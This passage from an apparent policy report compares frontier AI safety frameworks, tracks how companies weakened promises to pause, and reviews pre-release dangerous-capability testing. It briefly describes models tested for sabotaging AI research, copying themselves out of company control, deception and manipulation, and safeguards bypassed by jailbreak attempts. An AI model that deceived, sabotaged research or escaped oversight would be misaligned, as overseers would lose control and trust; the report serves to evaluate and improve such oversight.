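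| **Open weights** | Meta tests what people could do by retraining the model | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule; safeguards depend on how xAI releases the model | Recognises that downloads leave fewer ways to reduce risk |
| **If safeguards fall short** | No release; for critical models, limits on development too | Pause in development and deployment | No deployment | No development, release or use | The highest class needs a committee's approval |

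Meta is the only one of the five to publish the test scores required for several of its decisions, which makes its promises easier to check. The scores also show how much risk it might accept. On BioTIER, a test involving information that could help someone make biological weapons, a model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum drops to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the model's safeguards, so a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of these attacks and still meet the standard. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier releases.

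For loss of control, Meta begins closer testing once a model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Microsoft requires safeguards once a model reaches its high level for autonomy, which starts at tasks equivalent to several days of a person's work, or at doing most coding as well as an expert. The two thresholds are not quite comparable because Meta's triggers only more tests, but a model might get extra scrutiny at Meta long before Microsoft had to add safeguards.

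Meta's rules require tighter control of the weights of critical models, the most dangerous category, only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta attaches no such condition to models in the high category, one level below. The condition may reflect how hard it is to stop the most capable attackers, but Meta could also cite cost as a reason for weaker security on the models that need it most.

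Microsoft makes the clearest commitment to pause. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. However, it has not yet set thresholds for loss of control, the danger Suleyman talks about most. It says it is still researching how to test for that danger and what level of risk to accept.

Microsoft's framework covers the models the company builds. Microsoft also assesses another developer's model if it fine-tunes that model (trains it further) with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This probably excludes most of the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure or uses in Copilot, although its broader AI policies still apply to them.

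Amazon's promise is narrower because it only concerns deployment. Its threshold for AI research is also very high, since a model has to be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. One that did 90% of the work would not count. Amazon says in a report on the OECD's transparency website that it uses the framework to classify the risks of its main models, the Nova family.

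On paper, xAI has one of the strictest rules. It will continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But it doesn't publish its criteria for "acceptable", so an outsider could rarely show that it had broken the rule. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI promised to outline "quantitative thresholds", but the current text has no numerical thresholds.

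NVIDIA is a different case because it said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. It defines these as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a model just behind the leaders would not qualify. Simkin and colleagues score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, severity and how hard it is to detect or predict. Their example gives disinformation a score of 49, which is probably a placeholder because the listed values cannot produce it. NVIDIA considers the exact numbers less useful than the comparison between models.

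### Companies without a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Alibaba, Apple, Huawei, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are not among them. The list predates Google's April update, so it could miss a more recent policy.

A company without a framework may still test its models and add safeguards. But it has made no public promise about what it would do if a test result were bad, so outsiders have no commitment to hold it to. Of the six companies with a clear AGI aim, only Alibaba appears to have no framework.

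### What would happen to a model that can break into networks

Suppose a company has nearly finished training a general-purpose model. In tests, the model finds an unknown flaw in widely used server software and writes a working attack. It also takes over a simulated company network without setting off any alarms. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking could direct it. The company wants its engineers to start using the model now and plans to sell access to the public next month.

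**Google** would probably conclude that the model had reached its critical level for cyberattacks. It would then have to protect the weights, add safeguards, write a safety case and get its governance body to accept the remaining risk before selling access. But it could decide otherwise at several points:

- The level has no test score attached, so Google could judge that the model has not quite reached it.
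- Google could choose weaker security than it recommends if it considers the protection adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models.
- The engineers could start using the model without further safeguards, unless it had also reached a level for AI research or stealth.
- A few trusted outsiders could get the model early if the governance body approved.
- In its final decision, Google could give weight to a rival's equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

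**Meta** would have less freedom at the start. It first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. One of Meta's examples of a high result is taking over a corporate-scale network without triggering an alert, which this model did.

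Meta could then sell access only if safeguards brought the risk down to moderate or lower, but Meta would decide whether they had. It could also offer the model only to people who defend computer systems. Internal use counts as deployment, though Meta notes that not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment. Meta would have to restrict further development only if it rated the model critical. It would give that rating if continued development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if the model was essential to an attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk in the planned release.

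**Microsoft** would first notice the model's strong results on general tests of reasoning and coding, then examine its hacking ability more closely. The model fits Microsoft's description of high risk well, since that description includes helping people with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks by discovering new flaws. Microsoft would have to restrict access to the weights, encrypt them and reduce the risk to low or medium. Executives would also have to agree that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. If the safeguards did not work well enough, Microsoft would have to pause both development and release.

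Microsoft's main discretion is in how it rates the risk. It describes its levels in words and can consider how much the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. If it decided that the model added little, it could rate the risk as medium and would not need to take the stricter steps. It also decides for itself whether it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" a risk. Its framework does not specify whether the engineers could use the model in the meantime.

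This model fits **Amazon**'s threshold almost exactly, because it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Amazon could not release the model until it had added safeguards and senior leaders had approved them. It would also have to protect the weights, but the framework would not stop its engineers from using the model or developing it further. Amazon would have to judge whether the model went beyond other publicly available tools and whether the safeguards were appropriate. The safeguards would not have to stop every attack. For example, Amazon says it can be sufficient to prevent malicious users from reliably accessing the ability.

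**xAI** would test the model's hacking skills and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It would then decide whether the risk was acceptable for development, release and use by its engineers. It might limit the full model to trusted customers or government agencies, but it does not commit to any of these measures. xAI says that today's frontier models, with the right tools, can give attackers meaningful help. It does not publish its risk tiers, so readers cannot tell from the text whether this hypothetical model would cross one.

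The five texts differ most on the engineers' request. Google and Amazon could let the engineers start immediately, though all five companies would have to do something before selling access. Some of the rules are also weakest in the months before a release, when outsiders know least about a model.

### The competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard when rivals' models carry similar risk or have weaker protection. Google DeepMind's clauses are the most explicit. It argues that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company can also lower its recommended security when a model has no meaningful advantage over public models with weaker security.

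Google applies the first of these clauses to misuse but not to AI research or misalignment. The distinction makes sense because a hacker who can't get help from one model can turn to another, while a rival's misaligned model doesn't make Google's own model safer.

The other companies take rivals into account less explicitly. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which could include rivals' AI models, although its example is internet search. A competitor's new release could therefore move a model below one of these thresholds even if the company doesn't change its framework.

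Meta's framework has no clause that lets it loosen safeguards because rivals have done so. Its main cyber scenarios compare an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. But Meta also uses uplift studies, which compare people who have the new model with a control group who do not. The control group may use "existing AI models", so if it had a strong rival model, the new one might appear to add little. xAI's framework has no clause about competitors, but its standard of acceptable risk is so open-ended that xAI could take them into account anyway.

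The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if an equally capable model is freely available. Suppose anyone can download a model that finds software flaws as well as Google's does. If Google blocks requests to find flaws, most determined attackers will use the other model, while security staff lose a useful tool. The argument is strongest when the other model's weights are open, because nobody can recall them. Google similarly says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

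The main objection is that every company can loosen its safeguards in response to the others. If one company releases a model with weak protection, a second can cite it to justify slightly weakening its own, and a third can then cite both. Each decision might add only a little risk and break no promise, but the industry could end up with much weaker safeguards than any company would have chosen at the start.

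The claim that a second model adds little risk can also be wrong. Two models may have different weaknesses, so an attacker who fails with one might succeed with the other. The rival might later improve its safeguards or withdraw its model, which would make the comparison out of date. Google DeepMind says it may update its assessments after release, but does not promise to do so when a rival makes such a change. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to conclude that a competitor's is just as dangerous.

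The clauses seem easiest to defend when the other model has open weights and independent tests show that it is equally capable. They are much harder to defend when the other model is closed, because the company that owns it can still fix it.

Google's most demanding threshold covers a model able to replace its AI researchers. Google warns that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic and recommends its highest security level for it. But it adds that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". If other companies did not adopt it, Google could settle for whatever security it considered adequate. Google does not promise to tell the public when a rival's weaker security has influenced its decision.

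## Which safety promises were kept, missed or weakened

Large technology companies have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and some of those promises are now old enough to check. The easiest to check include a specific action and a date, such as publishing a framework before a particular summit, but many include neither. A company can also weaken a promise before it has to act on it. This doesn't break the promise, but the public loses a commitment it was relying on.

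### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Inflection made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. NVIDIA and seven other companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI and the large Chinese companies never signed.

The signatories promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses. They also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.

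The promises did not always make clear which models they covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 among the examples. If that threshold rises as the industry advances, a company just behind its rivals could keep releasing models that the commitments never cover. The September text compares each new model with the company's own best, which removes this loophole for NVIDIA but not for the July signatories.

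Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the commitment on testing, for example, they asked separately whether a company had tested its models internally, whether it had brought in outside testers and whether it had covered all the listed risks. A company got a point only if its own public documents contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

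Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and NVIDIA 50%. One indicator is worth about three percentage points, so Google scored only one indicator higher than Microsoft. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, and the two comparators, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored highest, at 83% and 80%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, NVIDIA and Apple, got no points for it, while Microsoft met two of the three indicators. The study gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other figures, because the five companies that scored got at most two points each, which could not bring the average above 21%. Some companies may have stayed silent deliberately, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief. But for each indicator, at least one company had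 disclosed something, so the silent companies could probably have said more.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every risk the White House had listed; none of the large technology companies did. Google and one other company, not OpenAI, were the only ones to show that they gave their trust and safety staff real authority.

The scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no points, and some companies got points for doing very little. Companies that made no audio or image models passed the indicators on automatically labelling such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and attribute much of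 the difficulty to the commitments' vague wording.

It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the researchers suspect that the July companies were already working in ways that fitted the commitments, in which case they could score well without changing their practices.

### The Seoul commitments

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that threshold, the company was not to develop or deploy the model.

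| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | Did not sign | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | September 2023 | Joined later | 2025 |
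| Apple | July 2024 | Did not sign | None on METR's list |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent | Did not sign | Did not sign | None on METR's list |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all met the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Google published its first version a few days before the Seoul summit, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported the second version a week before the Paris summit. Meta published its framework the day before Google's second version. METR (2025) notes that IBM and Samsung also published similar documents in response to the commitments.

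This promise probably changed what companies did. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six developers' policies with the British government's list of best practices in late 2023, and found that only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind. Google was still preparing one, and Microsoft referred to the one OpenAI was writing. Sixteen months later all six had frameworks. Some might have written one anyway, but Meta and Google published theirs within a day of each other, just before the summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

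xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models that it had not begun to develop. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, by May 10, 2025, but took until August 20. The delay mattered because Grok 4 came out in July, when xAI had no final framework to apply to it.

In the Seoul text, companies promised to publish a document by a set date and to say how much risk would be too much. The first promise was easier to keep, and most companies still leave the limit on risk largely to their own judgement. A company can therefore publish on time while doing much less to set a limit that would restrict its choices.

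### How Google's promise to pause changed

The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments is the promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous. Google and Meta each included a version of this promise in their early frameworks and later reworded it.

| Framework | What happens if safeguards are not good enough |
|---|---|
| Google 1.0, May 2024 | Google "would put on hold" development or deployment, or add other protocols |
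| Google 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold; gives examples of conditions that make the risk acceptable |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a hold; the conditions are no longer just examples |
| Meta 1.1, February 2025 | "Stop development" for critical models, "Do not release" for high-risk ones |
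| Meta 2, April 2026 | "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models, "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones |

Under Google's 2024 promise, if a model did well enough on the early-warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could either pause or add more precise tests. Either way, it promised to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and not to deploy a model at that level without appropriate safeguards.

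In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) made the promised pause an optional part of a response plan, so an outsider could no longer say that Google had broken the promise by carrying on. In version 3.0, it replaced the sentence about pausing with conditions for accepting the risk.

Like the current version, version 3.0 let Google keep training a model at a critical level if it protected the weights adequately. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which covers development as well as deployment. Preventing people outside the company from using or stealing a model does not address the risk of misalignment, though Google could argue that it keeps the risk of misuse tolerable.

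Google also dropped several numbers from later versions. In the 2024 version, it aimed to run new tests each time a model's effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms and data. In version 2.0, Google said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 1.0 gave three times faster as an example of the threshold for speeding up AI research, and version 2.0 changed this to twice as fast. Google later replaced the figure with "substantially" faster.

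A smaller edit to the same threshold may matter more. In version 2.0 the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, but since version 3.0 it has covered only a model that "has been used" that way. On a literal reading, a model with the ability does not reach the threshold until Google has used it and seen the result, even though the threshold is part of an early-warning system.

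Google weakened its promise to stop, but it strengthened other parts of its framework. Version 3.0 called its rules on misaligned models "illustrative only" and attached no conditions to them, whereas Google DeepMind now has to assess the remaining risk from a stealthy model and find it acceptable. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model. It deleted the words "for example" from its conditions for accepting risk, which leaves Google less room to add others.

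### How Meta's promise changed

Meta's change looks worse at first sight, since "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations". The rules underneath changed less than the labels.

Meta (2025) said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios, if it could not reduce the risk. A threat scenario is an essential part of a path to catastrophe, such as breaking into a well-protected company network. The word "uniquely" made this condition hard to meet. Even if a model met it, Meta could look for other barriers to a catastrophe, write new scenarios based on them and rate the model again, so its own analysis could allow development to continue.

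Under version 2, a model can also be critical if continued development "could substantially contribute" to a scenario, which should cover more models. Meta may continue developing a critical model only after it has finished its risk assessments and has tested its safeguards and found them sufficient. In 2025, Meta only needed to have "identified" adequate safeguards. Version 2 still requires a pause in effect, because development of a model without such safeguards would have to wait.

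The new text has weaknesses, though. One passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before development can continue, while the summary table requires only "acceptable levels". Meta could rely on the looser wording. Meta also used to promise to limit access to a critical model to a small number of experts, but now promises only "heightened access controls".

The other two large American companies on the list did not weaken their promises in this way. Microsoft's 2025 framework already contained its promise to pause, and Amazon's framework has not changed. But Microsoft was not yet training its own frontier models when it made the promise, so a pause would have disrupted little of its work.

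### xAI's missing numbers and the comparators

xAI's final framework of August 2025 contained two numerical limits. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The current framework has neither.

xAI's limit on dishonesty was a poor safeguard, because a model that lies 45% of the time would pass. xAI could have replaced it with a better test, but instead removed it without publishing another number, so outsiders can no longer run the test and show that xAI has broken its own rule.

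Anthropic and OpenAI also loosened their promises. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' conclusion fits Google's text better than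 Meta's.

### Late and missing model reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model report. It said that the release was experimental, that it wanted feedback before the full launch, and that it had already tested the model for safety. A short model card followed on April 16, and a longer one at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting them.

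Anyone could use this model, so Google's explanation is less reasonable than it would be for a small trial with selected testers. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and users had this one for three weeks before they could read about its risks. It is less clear whether Google broke a promise, because it had told the White House that it would report on significant new models but had not committed to a deadline.

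xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, also without a report, and published one on August 20, the same day as its final framework. That was a delay of six weeks, twice as long as Google's. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so it had made fewer promises about reporting to break. This is an awkward feature of any record of promises, because a company can keep it clean by promising little.

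Google published a model card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of its release in November 2025, and xAI did the same for its next, Grok 4.1, that month. The criticism may have helped, though two releases are too few to show a habit. Google's current framework sets no deadline for publishing such reports.

Meta has made a firmer promise. Since April 2026 it has committed to publishing a report on each frontier release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and to updating the report after a major incident. It presented its first report, on Muse Spark, the day it released the model, but "timely" leaves some room for argument. After only a preliminary assessment, Meta can also test a model on a limited share of its users, which can still be a very large number of people. It can then describe the findings later, in the report on the full release.

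### Learning from experience or retreating under competition

Many of these changes have an innocent explanation. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework "exploratory" and expected it to change substantially. The company had no experience of applying such rules, and some of them may have turned out badly. For example, a schedule based on computing power could miss a model that improves because it has better tools, and keeping a bad rule like that just to look consistent would not make a company safer.

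The other explanation is that companies had more to lose by keeping a promise to stop as the models got better and rivals got closer. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, which dropped the hold, offers some support for this. It also allowed Google, for the first time, to count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason for releasing a dangerous model. Under version 2.0, other companies' models could affect only the recommended security, and the example given was a widely available model that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 changed the example to a publicly available model with weaker security. These changes look like a response to competition, although Google would say it had come to understand better how much risk one more model adds.

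A change log could help to tell the two apart if it included the wording of each deleted commitment, what was wrong with it and what replaced it. Google's log for version 3.0 gives only the dates of the earlier versions. The log for 3.1 lists six changes, all additions or extra detail, and contains no explanation of the missing hold. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls version 2 "more rigorous" and describes the new risks and reports, but does not mention that "Stop development" was removed.

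A company's reasons are more convincing when others can check them. A company could use "the science is evolving" to justify almost any edit. If Google had said that the old rule made it pause because of a faulty test, and had published the test, readers could judge whether deleting the rule was the right fix.

Timing is also useful evidence, but it can be ambiguous. Google removed the hold in September 2025, a few months after it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google may have learned from this first real alert that the old rule was clumsy, or it may have realised that the rule might soon hurt its interests. Either would have led to a new framework at about the same time.

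Meta announced its new framework together with its safety report on Muse Spark, so the public could not read the new rules before Meta applied them. There is no evidence that Meta wrote the rules to fit the model, but it could have ruled that out with little effort by publishing them some months earlier.

If companies were revising their promises only because they had learned more, they would sometimes strengthen their promises to stop development, as Meta did when it widened its definition of a critical model. Google has tightened its commitments on security, assessment and the treatment of misaligned models, but it weakened its promise to put development on hold in version 2.0, dropped it in 3.0 and did not restore it in 3.1. Retreat is therefore the more likely explanation for the missing promise, though not for Google's other changes.

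New laws may also partly explain why companies weakened their promises. Once a regulator can hold a company to its own safety framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any sentence that promises more than the law requires. The public would then have a weaker promise for reasons unrelated to what the company had learned or what its rivals were doing.

No large company has announced that one of its models met the conditions for a pause under its own framework, so outsiders have not seen whether a company would keep its promise to pause. Until that happens, companies could make their revisions much easier to judge by also assessing the first model released under a new framework against the old one. The new wording would be much less worrying if both versions led to the same decision. If only the new one allowed the release, the company would have to explain why the old rule was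 wrong.

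## What the companies test before release and what they report

Each company relies mostly on tests that it designs, runs and interprets itself, whichever version of its framework it applies. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the model will pass even under a strict framework. Google and Meta describe their tests at length and xAI does so briefly. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results from Alibaba.

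### From a threat to a release decision

Testers begin a dangerous-capability evaluation by writing a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm, what resources that person has and which steps would be hard without help. They choose tasks that resemble those steps, try to get the model's best performance on them (elicitation) and score the results. The company then compares the scores with its threshold and decides whether to release the model. A mistake at any stage can make the model look safer than it is.

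Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Google used intelligence about real cyberattacks to pick representative ones for its tests. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 had no results on automating AI research, so none of its scores could have shown a danger in that area.

The tasks may also represent the real threat poorly. Google's first set of cyber tasks has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, that test skills such as scouting a target and building tools. A real attacker has to combine these skills, so Google added a harder set that simulates whole attacks. Biology is more difficult to test because much laboratory skill is physical, and Google says it is an open question how well written tests indicate real danger. For AI research, Google uses only five tasks, a small sample of what a research lab does. They come from a set of seven that each take a person several hours, and Google left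 out the two that need internet access.

Small task sets also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty. If a model fails all 12 tasks in a set, and those tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, its true success rate could still be 22%, because a model with that rate would fail all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Elicitation matters because an attacker can try more than once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. The real gain is usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Meta gave Muse Spark up to 30 attempts at each puzzle in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges.

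A model that refuses to answer will also score badly, even if a determined attacker could get round the refusal. Meta and xAI therefore ran some tests on "helpful-only" versions, without the usual training to refuse. The institute lists no such version among Google's methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without outside tools. This is sensible for security, but real attackers would have tools, so Meta treats those results as a lower bound.

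More computing power doesn't always improve a model's performance. In Google's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse in Deep Think mode, which spends longer on each answer, than without it. Google tested the model both ways in the cyber domain, but the institute's summary mentions only Deep Think for the other domains. If the model was better without Deep Think at some of those tasks too, Google may have underestimated its abilities.

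An average score can hide a worrying result. Google compares a model's average on the AI research tasks with an alert threshold, so a model could be excellent at one kind of research and still score below the threshold.

A model's final risk rating depends heavily on whether the company requires evidence that the model is dangerous or evidence that it is safe. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give accurate and actionable information about weapons but left out too much detail at the critical stages, and placed the model below even the alert threshold. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a biological or chemical catastrophe, and rated its risk as high before safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic also put their flagship models in categories that call for stronger protection. Google may have been right, since the four models have different abilities and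 the companies use different thresholds. But the same test results could lead one company to conclude that a model leaves out important details and another to conclude that it can't rule out serious harm.

Companies can also change a model after testing it. Google made what it called "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of framework tests. In its survey response to the institute, Google selected the option for having described all such changes in the model's documentation, but added that the model card did not mention them. Meta said it released the same version of Muse Spark that it had tested.

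### What the reports contain

The Future of Life Institute's index, whose evidence ends in early June 2026, gives these results for the flagship models of four of the large technology companies:

| | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark | xAI: Grok 4.1 | Alibaba: Qwen 3.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Below the alert threshold | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Similar to other models; no risk level given | No results found |
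| **Cyberattacks** | Reached the alert threshold, not the critical level | Moderate | Similar to other models, well below human experts; no risk level given | No results found |
| **AI research and loss of control** | Below the alert threshold | Moderate or lower | Deception increased; no results on AI research | No results found |
| **Manipulation** | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing a belief; below the alert threshold | No separate result | Manipulation increased; no risk level given | No results found |
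| **Elicitation** | Longer thinking, tools, conversations of several turns | Repeated attempts, tools, helpful-only version | Version without safeguards | Not described |
| **Outside testers named** | Three | Eight | None | None |
| **Date of report** | Methods mostly in a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro | April 28, 2026, 20 days after launch | November 2025, on the day of release | No report found on these risks |

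The 3.6 in Google's column is an odds ratio. Google's study compared people who talked to the model with people who got the information without AI. If 20% of people would change their belief without AI (odds of 0.25), a ratio of 3.6 means that about 47% would change it after talking to the model (odds of 0.9). That is a big effect, but 3.6 was the highest ratio Google measured, not the average. Google had found the same maximum for Gemini 3 Pro, and it concluded that neither result reached the alert threshold.

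Google did not consider Gemini 3.1 Pro a new flagship under its framework, so it gave only short summaries in the model card. Readers have to consult Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) for most of the methods. This avoids repetition, but readers can easily confuse the tests Google ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with those it had run on Gemini 3 Pro.

The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft. In July 2025, Amazon published an evaluation of Nova Premier, a model from its previous generation. Amazon tested the model in the three domains its framework covers, using automated tests, expert attackers and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release. Customers can't learn much from those results about the newer Nova 2 models. Microsoft is still developing its general-purpose frontier model, so it has not yet published the report that would best show how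 it applies its framework.

### A detailed report and a thin one

Samadi suggests in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that these documents should let an outside reader follow the company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Meta comes much closer to this standard with Muse Spark than xAI does with Grok 4.1.

When Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had evaluated the model under its new framework. Meta summarised its findings at the launch and said it had tested the model before and after adding safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the full results for the framework's three domains and finds the remaining risks acceptable.

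The biology section shows why it is useful to test a model before and after adding safeguards. Meta tested whether the model had scientific knowledge, could work out why a laboratory experiment had failed, and could carry out longer scientific tasks with software tools. It ran these tests on the ordinary model, a helpful-only version and Meta AI, the assistant that people use. The helpful-only version shows roughly what someone could do after getting past the refusals, and the other two show how much the safeguards help. Meta rated the unprotected model's risk as high and explained which results worried it. It then argued that filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and adding guardrails had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta describes each of these steps, so readers can challenge them.

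For loss of control, Meta asked whether its tests and automated monitoring would be reliable enough to catch a problem. It concluded that Muse Spark could not yet sustain the long, creative technical work that might speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. Meta also checked whether the model would sabotage AI research or try to copy itself out of the company's control. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that some of the behavioural tests came from PropensityBench, which was developed by researchers from the university and Scale AI, a data and testing company.

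Meta later published a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta concluded that the mode stayed within the same risk levels as the ordinary model. Separate testing makes sense because several copies might solve a task that one could not.

The weakest part of Meta's reasoning is the step from reduced risk to "moderate or lower" risk, which is still Meta's own judgement. The institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment and Google a C+. The grade also covers outside review, trials with people and rewards for reporting flaws, so a company can write a good report and still get a poor grade.

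xAI's report on Grok 4.1 was only a few pages long. For biology, it tested general knowledge, the ability to correct faulty laboratory protocols, understanding of scientific papers, genetic cloning and knowledge of chemistry. It removed the model's safeguards for these tests and compared some results with human scores, both of which are good practice. But its conclusion was that Grok 4.1 performed about as well as Grok 4 and other companies' models. If every company's models became more dangerous at the same rate, xAI could reach the same conclusion each time.

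Grok 4.1 also scored worse than its predecessor on deception and manipulation. xAI did not assign the model a risk level or explain in the report how large an increase would have been too much, or how it used the scores in deciding to release the model. The institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a breach of its thresholds to a release decision.

Some of this criticism may be out of date. The institute assessed Grok 4.1, although xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, almost two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The newer card is organised around malicious use and loss of control, and adds an assessment of weapons, cyber and manipulation abilities under xAI's framework. It does not list AI research as a separate domain. xAI has since released other models, including Grok 4.3.

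### What outsiders can learn without a report

Outsiders can test any model they can use, which helps in assessing Alibaba. A preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that mostly checks how models handle harmful requests. This was the highest score among the eight models for which the institute had results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each scored 0.87.

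Results differed on a much more specialised test from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which measures how models respond to expert-level questions about hazardous virology. Lower scores are better. Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 99.5, while Grok 4.3 scored 43.9. The institute describes the measure as a refusal rate, but it counts lower scores as better, so the figures are probably the share of questions the models answered. If so, Qwen was very good at refusing ordinary harmful requests but answered nearly all the expert-level virology questions. The test may not reflect filters that companies add to their own apps, but it is a good reason not to treat a high general safety score as evidence that a model will refuse to help with weapons.

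### Who tests from outside, and on what terms

Companies also ask outsiders to test models before release. The terms matter a lot, because a tester with a heavily protected model and no right to publish may add little to the company's own account. Google and Meta described their arrangements to the institute, as did OpenAI:

| | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 (comparator) |
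|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest level of access** | Filters relevant to the tester's subject switched off | Helpful-only version without filters | Helpful-only version without filters |
| **Longest continuous access** | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks |
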